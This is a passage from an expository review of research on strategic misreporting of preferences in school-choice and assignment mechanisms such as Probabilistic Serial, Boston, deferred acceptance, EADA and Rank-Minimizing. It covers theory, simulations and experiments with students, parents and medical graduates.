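The first percentage rises quickly partly because it counts a market if even one person could gain, and a larger market has more people who might. It also allows that person to have any utilities, however unusual. The zeros in the last column follow from weak strategy-proofness, which Bogomolnaia and Moulin had proved. When people can receive several items each, the zeros disappear and the warning is much more serious.

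Hosseini and colleagues then gave people specific utilities. In their baseline, utility falls by the same amount with each step down the ranking, so with three items the second choice is worth half as much as the first. This is below the three-quarters threshold for three people and three items, so nobody can gain in any of the 24% of profiles in the first row. They also varied people's attitude to risk. At their first level of risk aversion, the second of three items is worth 73% as much as the first, which is still just below the threshold, and at the next level it is worth 88%. In larger markets too, the share of manipulable profiles and the size of the gains grew with risk aversion and with the number of items per person. When people were risk-seeking and there were no more items than people, the share of manipulable profiles fell towards zero. They measured the gain for the person who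 could benefit most in each profile, so a typical person could gain less.

Random rankings are a poor model of a city where most families want the same few schools, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the simulations with rankings clustered around one or five reference rankings, and with a model in which each ranking becomes more likely once somebody has it. They found the same patterns, though manipulability grew a little more slowly. They suggest that people with similar tastes compete for the same items and so leave each other fewer chances to manipulate.

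### Many copies of each item

These simulations have a single copy of each item, which suits houses or individual offices better than school seats. Kojima and Manea (2010), in *Incentives in the probabilistic serial mechanism*, proved that, for a fixed set of item types and a person with given utilities, the person cannot gain by misreporting once there are enough copies of each type, whatever the others report. This is stronger than strategy-proofness in the large, because the gain from misreporting reaches exactly zero in a finite market, even if the person knows everyone else's ranking.

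The three-person example shows why. Suppose there are k copies of each item and k people with each of the three rankings, and only one person with the ranking b, a, c considers reporting a, b, c. The truth still gives her a 3/4 chance of b. Her misreport now speeds up the consumption of a only slightly, and other people with her ranking go on eating b while she is away. If a is worth a fraction v of b, and c is worth nothing, the eating procedure gives

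gain from the misreport = [1 − 4k(1 − v)] ÷ [4(2k + 1)]

With v = 0.9, she gains 0.05 by misreporting when there is one copy of each item and 0.01 when there are two, but she loses when there are three. The number of copies needed to eliminate the gain depends on her utilities. If v is 0.99, she gains from misreporting until there are 25 copies, although at ten copies the gain is already only about 0.007.

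Che and Kojima (2010) showed in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms* that the lotteries from PS and RSD converge as the number of copies of each item type grows without limit, so the efficiency advantage of PS over RSD also fades. In the example, as copies and people multiply, person 1's chance of getting b under RSD falls from 5/6 towards 3/4, which is her chance under PS when she reports truthfully, whatever the market's size.

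## What do people do under Probabilistic Serial?

Hugh-Jones, Kurino and Vanberg tested PS in the laboratory and found that participants misreported their preferences in the wrong situations. A year later, Mennle and colleagues recruited people online and found that they used a simple method to look for better rankings, one that works almost as well as perfect calculation in simulations. The first result suggests that people miss gains from misreporting, while the second suggests that they could get most of those gains with modest effort. The two experiments gave people rather different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement.

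### Misreports in the wrong places

Hugh-Jones and colleagues gave participants simple assignment problems. In theory, participants have an incentive to misreport under PS in only some of these problems. The researchers also tested RSD, where misreporting never helps. According to Hakimov and Kübler's *Experiments on Matching Markets* (2019), no participant started out with the right to keep an item, unlike the sitting tenants in many housing experiments. The experimenters drew one allocation from the lottery and paid participants for that allocation, rather than for the lottery's expected value.

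The prediction that people would misreport is based on Nash equilibrium, a set of reports in which no one can do better by changing only their own report. In the three-person example from the first section, it is an equilibrium for person 1 to report a, b, c instead of her true b, a, c while persons 2 and 3 tell the truth. If all three told the truth, person 1 could do better by misreporting, so that is not an equilibrium.

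Participants misreported little in the problems where misreporting was an equilibrium, but to a significant degree where it brought no benefit. Hugh-Jones and colleagues concluded that people may not reveal their true preferences under PS.

The second half of the finding is more surprising. Hosseini and colleagues read the result as showing that people are *less* likely to misreport when misreporting is an equilibrium. If people stayed honest only because they disliked lying or didn't bother to look for a manipulation, they would be honest in both kinds of problem. If they filled in the form at random, they would misreport about equally often in both. So if that reading is right, participants were responding to the wrong feature of the problems.

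One possible explanation is that participants try to avoid competition for their favourite. This is often a good strategy under the Boston mechanism, but it can be the opposite of what someone should do under PS. In the three-person example, person 1 gains by misreporting because nobody else starts on her favourite, b. If she were worried about competition, she would see that she has b to herself at the start and report truthfully. If all three people instead had the ranking b, a, c, the competition for b would tempt her to put a first, and she would get 0.60 instead of 0.63. She would choose the wrong report in both cases. This is a conjecture about what participants were thinking, but it would produce both halves of the finding.

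The loss in the second case is also small, only 0.03, so a participant has little reason to think hard about it.

### How much of this is about PS?

Part of the pointless misreporting under PS probably has nothing to do with how PS works. According to Hakimov and Kübler, some participants also misreported under RSD, which is about the simplest mechanism available. In another experiment that they survey, Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez tested a version of RSD for campus housing in 2002, and about 73.5% of those who took part in the draw submitted their full true ranking. In a 1994 experiment with a fixed order of turns instead of a random one, 80% of participants told the truth in most of the problems, and fewer did in the rest.

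The misreports don't seem to have ruined the outcomes. PS was significantly more efficient than RSD in some problems and no different in others, and efficiency is the main argument for choosing PS. A university might reasonably accept some confused rankings if the rooms still go to people who value them. But it could not treat the submitted rankings as a survey of which rooms students like, which is closer to what Hugh-Jones and colleagues were worried about.

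### Was honesty a mistake?

The first half of the finding may mean that participants earned less than they could have, but that depends on what the others did. An equilibrium report is a best response only if the other participants also play their equilibrium strategies, and the second half of the finding gives some reason to doubt that they did.

Person 1 in the earlier example has utilities of 1 for b, 0.9 for a and 0 for c. If persons 2 and 3 each tell the truth with the same probability and otherwise submit one of the other five rankings at random, a calculation over all 36 combinations of their reports shows that the misreport a, b, c raises her expected utility only when that probability is above about 67%. At 73.5%, the rate of honesty in Chen and Sönmez's experiment, her expected gain falls from 0.05 to less than 0.01. A participant who expected the others to make mistakes this often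 could expect to gain almost nothing from the equilibrium misreport, and if she expected slightly more mistakes, honesty would have been her best response.

She would also have found it hard to learn the answer from her payments. Because only one item was drawn each time, she would have had to play each report about 500 times to detect the 0.05 difference in her average earnings with confidence (say, at twice its standard error).

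So a low rate of misreporting in these problems is weaker evidence of bad decisions than it seems. The misreports that brought no benefit are better evidence, at least where they left participants worse off.

### Searching one swap at a time

Because finding the best response under PS is NP-hard, Mennle and colleagues asked what people do instead. They studied PS and two variants of the Boston mechanism. Mennle and Seuken describe two variants that are in use. In the classic one, a student can waste a round by applying to a school that is already full. In the adaptive one, which is more common in Europe, she applies in each round to her favorite school that still has places.

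The paper calls the simple methods local manipulation strategies and describes them as heuristics based on "local, greedy search". A local change to a ranking usually means swapping two neighbouring items. A greedy searcher starts from her true ranking, tries every such swap, adopts the one that helps most, and repeats until no swap helps.

In the three-person example, person 1 starts from the ranking b, a, c, worth 0.75. Swapping the last two items doesn't change its value. Swapping the first two gives a, b, c, worth 0.80. The only new swap from there gives a, c, b, worth 0.47, so she stops at a, b, c, which is her best response.

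The method also copes with the example that Wang and colleagues built to push the gain from PS towards its upper limit. In the version with ten people, person 1 values items 1 to 4 almost equally, and her best response is to leave item 1 until after the other three. She can get there in three swaps, moving item 1 down one place each time:

| Start of the submitted ranking | Utility | Share of the available gain |
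|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (truth) | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.556 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0.611 | 2/3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.667 | 1 |

Each swap she makes raises her utility by the same amount, until no further swap helps. This case is extreme in other ways, but it is easy to search because she would have to evaluate only 34 of the 3.6 million possible rankings, including those she checks before stopping.

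Mennle and colleagues proved that local strategies can still miss the best response. For example, suppose that under the Boston mechanism a student values school A at 1, B at 0.9, C at 0.8 and D at 0. Schools A, B and C will all fill up with students who rank them first. She has a one-in-ten chance at A or at B if she ranks it first, and top priority at C. Ranking the schools truthfully gives her an expected value of 0.1. Swapping A and B lowers this to 0.09, and the other two swaps of adjacent schools make no difference. If she changes her ranking only when a swap helps, she will therefore keep the truthful one, although ranking C first would get her 0.8. She could get there by moving C ahead of B, which gains her nothing, and then ahead of A, but she would need some reason to try the first swap.

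Philipp (2013), in *Simulation of boundedly rational manipulation strategies in one-sided matching markets*, found that under both PS and Boston, a person may have a profitable misreport without having a profitable local one. This qualifies earlier work by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who studied when ruling out profitable local misreports is enough to rule out all profitable misreports. Such a guarantee covers a whole mechanism and every possible preference, but a particular person may still be unable to reach her manipulation through a series of improvements. Philipp concluded that computational difficulty might protect a mechanism better than Carroll's results had suggested.

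The protection looks weak in practice, because local strategies usually came close to the best response in Mennle and colleagues' simulations. A parent in the Boston example would probably not need to search. She would notice that her child has priority at C and move it up two places to first, which is an obvious change for a person but not one that a method of swapping neighbouring schools would naturally make.

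### What the online workers did

The evidence that people search like this comes from an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers generated 339 instances in markets with five people and five items. With five items there are 119 possible misreports, but only four are a single swap of adjacent items away from the truth. Mennle and colleagues found that local manipulation strategies could largely explain how people manipulated.

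*Matching Experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, written by a student, describes a pilot at the University of Zurich in which workers learned either PS or the Boston mechanism. They then looked for beneficial manipulations in fixed scenarios while the experimenters tracked how they searched. Under both mechanisms, the workers found local manipulations more often than global ones. The pilot also showed that experimenters can select suitable workers on Mechanical Turk and teach them a complex mechanism.

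Even combined with the simulations, these results don't show that ordinary people manipulate PS almost optimally. The abstract of the 2015 paper comes close to saying so when it concludes that even bounded humans "can find near-optimal solutions almost all the time", but that is a claim about what people could do. The simulated searcher evaluates every swap correctly and continues until no swap helps. A person may search in the same style but make arithmetic errors or stop early. In the ten-person example, stopping after the first profitable swap would give her only a third of the available gain, yet an observer would still count her as having found a local manipulation.

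The experiment shows the direction in which people search, but the near-optimal payoffs come from a computer that searches in that direction without mistakes.

### Can both results be right?

They can, because a person must complete several steps to gain from a manipulation, and an experiment like the Zurich pilot completes some of them for her.

The pilot's workers knew that their task was to look for a manipulation. Someone who only has to submit a ranking may never ask whether a false one would serve her better, and if she does ask, she can't be sure that any would. I expect this difference to matter most for the first half of the 2014 finding, the missing manipulations. An explicit task also removes any reluctance to misreport, since the experimenter wants people to find the best false ranking.

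She also has to predict the others' reports, which a fixed scenario reduces to a calculation. In an equilibrium problem she has to form a belief about them, and a moderate amount of doubt can make the truth her best report, as the 67% threshold shows. A worker who finds a, b, c in a fixed scenario and then tells the truth in a real market may be behaving sensibly both times.

She then has to understand the mechanism well enough to evaluate a ranking. Training should help with this, and selection removes some of the people it wouldn't help. This is the most likely explanation for the second half of the 2014 finding. A person who believes that choosing a popular favourite puts her at a disadvantage under PS will misreport for no benefit, and a lesson on how the eating procedure works might stop her from doing so. Selection also limits how well the finding applies to school lotteries, because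 a city can't restrict its lottery to parents who understand it.

Someone searching a fixed scenario can try a harmful ranking, see that it is worse and discard it. If she has only one chance to submit, the harmful ranking is her report. Such reports matter a good deal for the average, since one can cancel the gains of several people who found the right manipulation.

I find the explicit task and the known reports the most persuasive of these differences, because they would matter even for people of equal ability. An experiment could test this by taking one set of PS problems and changing one feature at a time. It could show some participants the others' rankings, tell some that a better report may exist, and teach some the eating procedure. If showing the rankings alone led people to manipulate, their honesty would mostly reflect uncertainty about what others will report, and a university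 that published last year's room rankings might receive fewer honest reports.

Widespread manipulation might not benefit the people doing it. Philipp also simulated markets in which people kept revising their reports under PS and Boston until they reached an equilibrium. In his samples, truthful reporting never led to a worse outcome than the equilibrium, judged by how many people got their first choice, their second and so on. The comparison of total welfare was less clear.

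## Do people find the profitable misreport in school choice experiments?

A profitable misreport is much easier to find under the Boston mechanism than under PS. A student with a poor chance at her favourite school can rank first a good school that will admit her, without comparing lotteries or predicting everyone else's rankings. Most participants in experiments find this misreport without help, but they have more trouble with their second choice. Under mechanisms that are harder to game, most people misreport but hardly anyone profits.

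### Avoiding the popular school

Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice: an experimental study*, divided 432 students into groups of 36. Each group had 36 places at seven schools, with three places each at schools A and B and six at each of the other five. Each participant had priority at the school in her own district and earned up to $16, depending on which school she got. She knew only her own payments and submitted a single ranking, with no practice rounds.

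In one version, the payments made schools A and B popular, and only 14% of participants told the truth under the Boston mechanism, compared with 72% under DA. Three-quarters of the Boston participants moved their district school up, and 69% moved a small school down. In a second version, random payments reduced the competition for A and B, and the truth-telling rate was 28% under Boston and 56% under DA. The way Chen and Sönmez measured truth-telling somewhat raises DA's rate relative to Boston's. Under DA, they checked each ranking only down to the district school, where the participant was sure of a place, while under Boston they usually checked the whole ranking.

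The pattern of misreporting matched the incentives. Under Boston, participants whose favourite was A or B were less likely to tell the truth than the others. Under DA, the two groups did not differ significantly. Everyone whose favourite was her own district school told the truth.

This behaviour makes it hard to judge the Boston mechanism by the number of families who get the school they listed first, a figure school districts like to publish. In the experiment, 71% of the Boston participants got the school they listed first, but only 28.5% got their true favourite. When A and B were popular, the figures were 54% and 11%. The 11% doesn't prove that people chose badly, because at most ten of the 36 participants in each group (28%) could have got their favourite. According to the payment table, 32 of the 36 preferred A or B, which had only six places between them.

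*School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006), an early version of a study published two years later, varied what participants knew. Thirty students played in groups of five, competing for five places across three schools. They earned €15 for a place at their favourite school, €9 at their second choice and €3 at their last. Under the Boston mechanism, 87% ranked the schools truthfully when they knew only their own payments and the size of each school. The rate was 33% when they also knew which applicants each school favoured, and 37% when they knew everyone's payments and priorities.

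Most of those who misreported moved up the school where they had priority. They earned €8.23 on average, so they seem mainly to have been securing the €9 for their second choice. Suppose a participant who misses her favourite would end up at her last choice, and let p be her chance of getting her favourite. Securing the €9 then gives her more expected money only if

15p + 3(1 − p) < 9

which means that p must be below one half. A risk-averse participant might prefer the safe €9 even when her chances were better than that.

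This caution reduced the groups' total earnings. Under Boston, they earned 93% of the maximum when participants had no information about the others, 64% with partial information and 74% with full information. Every participant went through the three levels of information in the same order, so some of the change may reflect participants having had more time to think about the mechanism. Pais and Pintér (2008), the published version of the study, again found more manipulation under Boston than under DA.

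### The second choice is harder

Unlike Chen and Sönmez's participants, those in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting* (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016) knew enough about the others to compute a best response. Five students competed for two seats at one school, one seat at a second and one at a third, here called Gold, Silver and Bronze. Every student valued Gold at 100 points, Silver at 67, Bronze at 25 and no school at 0. Three "Top" students had priority over two "Average" students at every school, and lotteries broke ties. Participants played 15 rounds in the same role and saw everyone's assignment after each round.

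Under Boston, the Average students have practically no chance at Gold, so they should put Silver first. Silver then fills up in the first round, so a Top student who misses Gold and has ranked Silver second wastes a round in which somebody else can take Bronze. The Top students should therefore rank Gold first, Bronze second and Silver last. Featherstone and Niederle call the Average students' manipulation "skipping the top" and the Top students' manipulation "skipping the middle".

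The Average students learned their part of the equilibrium almost immediately. In the last five rounds, only 1.4% of their rankings were truthful, and about two-thirds put Silver first. The Top students did not learn theirs, ranking truthfully in 66% of cases and skipping the middle in 27%. In seven sessions of 15 rounds, all five students never played the equilibrium in the same round.

Skipping the middle was not always a Top student's best response, because some Average students put Bronze first and left Silver free. Featherstone and Niederle therefore looked at sessions in which the Top students' best response was stable over the last five rounds. In four of these sessions, with 12 Top students in total, the best response was to skip the middle. Two of the 12 did so in at least four of the five rounds, seven told the truth that often, and three followed no consistent strategy. In another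 session, telling the truth was the best response, and all three Top students did so. They may have done this with little calculation, since most Top students in the other four sessions told the truth even though skipping the middle was better.

When skipping the middle was the best response, it earned 75 points, compared with about 67 for reporting truthfully. Two students skipped the middle and got the full gain, while seven reported truthfully and got none of it. Those seven lost 11% of the best-response payoff, but at 1.5 cents a point this was only about 12 cents a round.

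Small stakes can't be the whole explanation, since the Average students also played for cents. A more likely reason is that skipping the middle takes an extra step of reasoning. An Average student can see from the priorities alone that Gold is out of reach, while a Top student has to realise that the Average students will misreport and fill Silver. The mistake also costs her money only when she misses Gold, which happens in about one round in three.

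Participants then played another 15 rounds in which each student's preferences and each school's priorities were random. In these rounds, truth-telling is a student's best response under Boston if the others are honest, whatever the student's utilities. Truth-telling rates were 58% under Boston and 66% under DA, which was not a statistically significant difference. The most common misreport under both mechanisms was to swap the first two schools. Boston participants responded to their incentives, since those who had been Average students became far more honest. Even so, about four in ten rankings under Boston were misreports that had no strategic purpose if the others were telling the truth.

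### What makes a manipulation obvious?

Troyan and Morrill (2020) proposed a formal way to separate manipulations that people are likely to notice from those they will probably miss. As Troyan (2022) explains in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, each ranking a person could submit has a best and a worst possible outcome across everything the others might report. A misreport is an obvious manipulation if its best outcome is better than the best outcome from telling the truth, or if its worst outcome is better than the worst from telling the truth.

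In the earlier Boston example, the student could end up at the worthless school C if she ranks A first, but she is certain to get B if she ranks B first. Ranking B first improves her worst case, so it is an obvious manipulation. Troyan and Morrill proved that obvious manipulations are exactly those a person can recognise if she knows the possible outcomes of each ranking but can't work out how the outcome depends on other people's reports. A group of parents who had recorded past rankings and placements but didn't understand the mechanism would be in this position.

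Under PS, the three-person example contains no obvious manipulation, at least if we apply the test to expected utilities. Person 1 always gets at least 0.63 by telling the truth. Any misreport can leave her with as little as that, because the others might submit the same ranking as hers. If she tells the truth, the best she can get is her favourite item for certain, which no misreport can beat.

The definition of an obvious manipulation doesn't fully match what people find easy. In Featherstone and Niederle's experiment, an Average student could end up without a school whatever she reported, and the truth could in principle get her into Gold. Putting Silver first was therefore not an obvious manipulation, yet nearly every Average student stopped telling the truth within a few rounds. They knew that three students with priority were likely to want the two seats at Gold, but by design, the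 definition doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. Skipping the middle wasn't an obvious manipulation either, and there the definition matches what the Top students did.

### Shortening a list

DA is strategy-proof for applicants, but in some markets the other side also submits rankings. When doctors apply to hospitals, for instance, a hospital can sometimes gain by truncation, which means leaving acceptable but less preferred doctors off its list. Castillo and Dianat (2016) studied this strategy theoretically and experimentally.

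Suppose doctor 1 prefers hospital X to Y, and doctor 2 prefers Y to X. Each hospital has one post. X prefers doctor 2, and Y prefers doctor 1, but both hospitals find both doctors acceptable. If everyone is honest, each doctor applies to their favourite hospital, so each hospital receives one application, from its second choice, and accepts it. If X instead lists only doctor 2, it rejects doctor 1, who then applies to Y. Y prefers doctor 1 and drops doctor 2, who then applies to X, so X gets its first choice.

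Truncation is risky. If Y had preferred doctor 2, it would have rejected doctor 1, and X would have ended up with nobody. X has to predict a chain of rejections that it can't observe. X's worst case is worse than if it reported truthfully, and its best case is no better, so truncation isn't an obvious manipulation.

Experiments suggest that people seldom reach equilibria that require such reasoning. Featherstone and Niederle cite several studies in which participants' behaviour was far from an equilibrium that involves misreporting, including Featherstone and Mayefsky (2015) and an assignment experiment by Fragiadakis and Troyan (2015). The only equilibrium in Fragiadakis and Troyan's experiment required misreports that were best responses whatever the participants' utilities, as long as the others followed their equilibrium strategies. Participants played this equilibrium about 1% of the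 time.

### Two mechanisms that are harder to game

Non-obvious manipulations are of practical interest because DA can leave two students who would both like to swap places, and some mechanisms that avoid this are not strategy-proof. If people don't notice how to manipulate those mechanisms, a city might get the better placements without much misreporting.

In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) explained two such mechanisms to participants using an example of three students and three schools with one place each.

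| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | B | A | C |
| Bob | A | B | C |
| Carl | A | C | B |

School A gives priority to Ann, then Carl, then Bob. School B gives priority to Bob, then Ann, then Carl. Under DA, Carl applies to A and displaces Bob, who applies to B and displaces Ann, who applies to A and displaces Carl. Carl goes to C, which leaves Ann at A and Bob at B, although each would prefer the other's school. If Carl had not applied to A, he would still have gone to C, but Ann and Bob would have got their favourite schools.

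Efficiency-Adjusted Deferred Acceptance (EADA), which Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, fixes this. The version that Freer and colleagues used runs DA, makes placements final at the schools that rejected nobody, and then runs DA again without those schools and their students. In the example, C rejected nobody, so Carl stays there. Without him, Ann gets B and Bob gets A. Carl now has what economists call justified envy, because he wanted A and has priority over Bob there. DA rules this out if everyone reports truthfully.

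The Rank-Minimizing mechanism (RM) ignores priorities. For each possible allocation, it adds up the positions of the students' assigned schools on their submitted lists. It then chooses the allocation with the lowest total, breaking ties at random. In the example, it chooses the same allocation as EADA, with a total of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

Carl can manipulate RM by reporting A, B, C instead of his true ranking A, C, B. Sending him to C now adds 3 to the total instead of 2. The allocation that sends him to C therefore has a total of 5, the same as one in which he gets A, Ann gets B and Bob gets C. This gives Carl an even chance of getting A, his favourite, and if he loses the draw he still gets C, as he would have by telling the truth. He gains by ranking second a school that somebody else wants more, and ranking last the school where the mechanism would otherwise send him.

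The same misreport would have hurt Carl if Ann and Bob had both ranked the schools A, C, B. If he had told the truth, he would have had a one-in-three chance of each school. With the misreport, he would have been certain to get B, his least favourite, because the assignment with the lowest total places him there.

Troyan proved that RM has no obvious manipulations. Whatever ranking a student submits, the others might submit the same one, and the random draw could then give her the worst of the places that have to be filled. No misreport can rule this out, so none has a better worst case than the truth. If she reports truthfully, her best case is her favourite school, which no misreport can improve on. Troyan and Morrill proved the same result for mechanisms that, like EADA, improve on a stable matching (one without justified envy).

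A rule of thumb can still exploit RM. Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism*, suggest keeping the schools one wants most at the top and filling the rest of the list with popular ones, as Carl did. This requires only a rough idea of which schools are popular. They simulated the strategy in artificial markets and with the preferences of 7,500 students in Amsterdam. Students who used it got better placements on average than honest ones, but it was risky, especially for those who aimed only at their first choice.

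### What parents did

Freer and colleagues tested DA, EADA and RM with 324 parents from the Colchester area in England, 108 for each mechanism. Another 216 participants, all students, faced DA, half of them for lower payments. Each market had 18 participants and 18 places at seven schools. Parents earned £55 for their favourite school, £40 for their second choice and so on down to £2 for the last. They ranked the schools once, using a table that showed the number of places at each school, how many others had priority over them there, and how many others had it as their favourite.

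Parents reported truthfully at nearly the same rate under each mechanism, but the consequences of misreporting differed. To measure these consequences, Freer and colleagues compared each parent's placement with the one they would have received by reporting truthfully, holding the other reports fixed. All percentages in the table are shares of the 108 parents who faced the mechanism. The last row combines the rates with the average gains and losses.

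| | DA | EADA | RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Misreported and changed their own placement | 13% | 27% | 47% |
| Gained by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Lost by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
| Average loss of those who lost, in places on their true ranking | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Average change over all parents, in places | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The 6% who gained under RM are about seven parents, or roughly 8% of those who misreported. On average, they moved up by just over one place, while about 44 others moved down by more than two. These figures depend partly on chance because RM breaks ties at random. When the results are averaged over all the tied allocations, 10% of parents gained and 53% lost.

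DA can't reward a misreport, so its column had to show zero, but the EADA column could have been above zero. Freer and colleagues identified at least one participant who could have moved from her third choice to her second by swapping her first two schools and her next two. They did not count how many parents had such an opportunity, so we can't tell from the experiment what share of the available gain people missed. On average, the misreports people chose made them worse off.

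The reason seems to be that parents used much the same rules of thumb under every mechanism. About 60% of those who misreported did not rank their true favourite first. Some moved popular schools down because they thought they couldn't get in. This often helps under Boston, but under DA it never helps and can hurt. Others kept their favourite first and moved a popular school up to second or third place. This is close to the strategy that works under RM, but it was rare and hardly more common under RM than under the other mechanisms.

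Misreporting reduced RM's advantage but did not eliminate it. If everyone had reported truthfully, the average rank of participants' assigned schools in their true preferences would have been 1.7 under RM, 2.4 under EADA and 2.7 under DA, where 1 is the favourite school. The actual averages were about 2.4, 2.7 and 2.8. Justified envy affected 51% of participants under RM, 29% under EADA and 14% under DA.

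Under DA, students told the truth about as often as parents, in 22% of cases, but they made more elementary mistakes. Some participants had such high priority at their favourite school that they were certain to get in if they ranked it first. Only one of 24 parents in this position under DA failed to rank it first, compared with 16 of 48 students. The groups are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people with similar truth-telling rates can make different kinds of error.

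### Two experiments that disagree

*School choice with consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) had found a very different pattern. According to Freer and colleagues, participants told the truth in 67% of cases under EADA and 44% under DA. EADA's allocations were efficient, meaning that no mutually beneficial changes remained, in 44% to 80% of cases, depending on how students consented to waive their priorities, compared with 6% for DA. In the experiment with parents, EADA's allocations were efficient in fewer than 3% of markets.

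Truth-telling accounts for much of the gap in efficiency. When Freer and colleagues replaced some of the parents' rankings with truthful ones in a simulation, the share of efficient EADA allocations rose to 33% when 70% of rankings were truthful and to 72% when 90% were. Sampling error is unlikely to explain why EADA increased truth-telling in one experiment but not in the other. With 108 parents per mechanism, the 3-point difference in truth-telling has a margin of error of about 12 points, which is too small to be consistent with the 23-point difference in the other experiment.

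Cerrone and her co-authors ran 20 rounds in markets of five students, who had full information about preferences and priorities. Repetition alone doesn't explain the higher rate of truth-telling, because truth-telling under EADA stayed flat across rounds. Full information doesn't obviously explain it either, since people in Pais and Pintér's experiment were less honest under DA when they knew more about the others. Freer and colleagues tested both parents and students under DA, and the difference between the two groups probably matters little there, but they did not test students under EADA.

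How the experimenters explained EADA may matter more. Cerrone and her co-authors described a procedure closer to Kesten's original, which changes students' rankings to remove applications that only cause trouble for others. Freer and colleagues chose a simpler version, which they considered easier to follow. People may report truthfully when they can't see how to game a complicated procedure, but try to game one that is described more simply. The table that parents saw may also have encouraged this, because it showed some of them that 11 other people had a particular school as their favourite, which makes competition hard to ignore. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but an experiment could test both by using two descriptions of EADA for the same market, with and without the popularity figures.

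The parents' results are evidence against the idea that people will report truthfully when profitable manipulations are hard to see. Under EADA and RM, profitable misreports exist but are not obvious. About three-quarters of parents misreported under these mechanisms, but they failed to find the profitable misreports.

### Does ability help?

Whether better reasoners gain from misreporting at others' expense seems to depend on the mechanism. Basteck and Mantovani (2018), in *Cognitive ability and games of school choice*, tested 192 students under Boston and DA and measured their ability with Raven's matrices, a visual pattern-completion test. According to Freer and colleagues' summary, high scorers successfully exploited the Boston mechanism, and low scorers were overrepresented at the less popular schools. This sorting largely disappeared under DA.

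Freer and colleagues used the same kind of test, with 12 puzzles. They expected high scorers to be more honest under DA, because they would understand that telling the truth is safe, and to do better under EADA and RM. Instead, high scorers were less honest overall, and there was no clear evidence that this depended on the mechanism. The odds of telling the truth fell by about 10% for each additional correct answer.

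Each additional correct answer was associated with a placement about 0.07 places worse under EADA and about 0.07 places better under DA. Freer and colleagues call the EADA pattern a sophistication trap, in which the people most inclined to look for a clever ranking are the ones it hurts. The evidence for the trap is fairly weak. When they used the full test of 36 puzzles, which excluded one group of students, the difference between EADA and DA was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. High scorers ranked schools less honestly whichever version of the test was used.

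## Why do people misreport when the truth is best?

Errors are easiest to study in strategy-proof mechanisms. No misreport can help a participant there, so an experimenter can recognise a bad ranking without knowing what anyone else submitted.

The 26% truth-telling rate under DA in the 2026 experiment with parents is unusually low. *Rankings-Dependent Preferences* (Kloosterman and Troyan, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of experiments by Hakimov and Kübler that put the usual range at 55% to 85%. Truth-telling also changes with things that should make no difference. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* (Rees-Jones and Shorrer, 2023) reviews a series of experiments by Pablo Guillen and co-authors, several of them on Top Trading Cycles (TTC), which gives everyone an item at random and then carries out all the trades that people's rankings call for, including trades in a circle among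 three or more people. TTC is strategy-proof, yet participants told the truth less often after learning that others were misreporting and, in one experiment, after receiving advice, whether it was right or wrong. In a classroom experiment, simply advising participants to be truthful increased truth-telling, but describing the mechanism reduced it, even when the description came with the advice.

Guillen and Veszteg (2021) altered DA so that the best report was the true ranking reversed. Only 16% of participants submitted it, while 68% told the truth under ordinary DA. People who had worked out their incentives should have done about equally well under both rules. Many of the honest participants under ordinary DA had probably just copied the order of the payments onto the form. The gap doesn't measure exactly how many, because the reversed rule is strange and may be harder to follow. Still,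 we can't treat the 68% truth-telling rate as the share of people who understood why they should tell the truth.

### Doctors and psychologists

American medical students have months to learn the rule that assigns them to hospital training posts, and their careers depend on it, whereas laboratory participants have a few minutes to learn an unfamiliar rule, with only a few dollars at stake. The National Resident Matching Program assigns the students with a modified version of DA. The modifications mean that it isn't perfectly strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that at most nine of the more than 20,000 applicants each year could gain by misreporting.

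Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students just after they submitted their lists for the 2012 match. Of the 561 in the analysis, 17% said their list was not their true order of preference. That figure probably overstates confusion, because most of these students gave reasons such as location or a partner's job, which an economist would count as part of their preferences. This less easily explains the answers of the 5% who said they had ranked strategically.

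Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, avoided the problem of interpretation by giving students a matching task with known payoffs. In the days after the 2017 deadline, 1,714 students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes, worth between $7.50 and $50 in gift cards. The instructions linked to the official training material and stated that the task used the same algorithm as the real match. Even so, 23.3% misreported. About two-thirds of these students listed all five programmes in the wrong order, and most of the others left some out.

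Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Part of this difference arose because the experimenters had assigned each student a random test score that affected admission, and students with low scores both earned less and misreported more. The misreporting rate was 28.6% in the second-lowest tenth of scores and 14.0% in the second-highest. Because the scores were random, differences in ability can't explain this pattern. People seem more likely to misreport when they are in a poor position in the market, whatever their ability, although students who did worse on a reasoning test also misreported more.

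The Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology offers direct evidence of misreporting outside experiments. Some programmes offer the same place with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarships are prestigious and come with no conditions, and nobody outside the match sees the lists, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer the unfunded place. *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examined 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a programme that also had funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the funded place lower or left it out.

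Every email from the matching system had told these applicants that misreporting could only hurt them. The 19.5% is a minimum, since it does not count an applicant who put her second-favourite programme first. Surveys also seem to miss many misreports. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants, only 29 of the 53 who had submitted one of these lists admitted it, so the 5% in the residency survey may be too low.

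### Misreports that cost nothing

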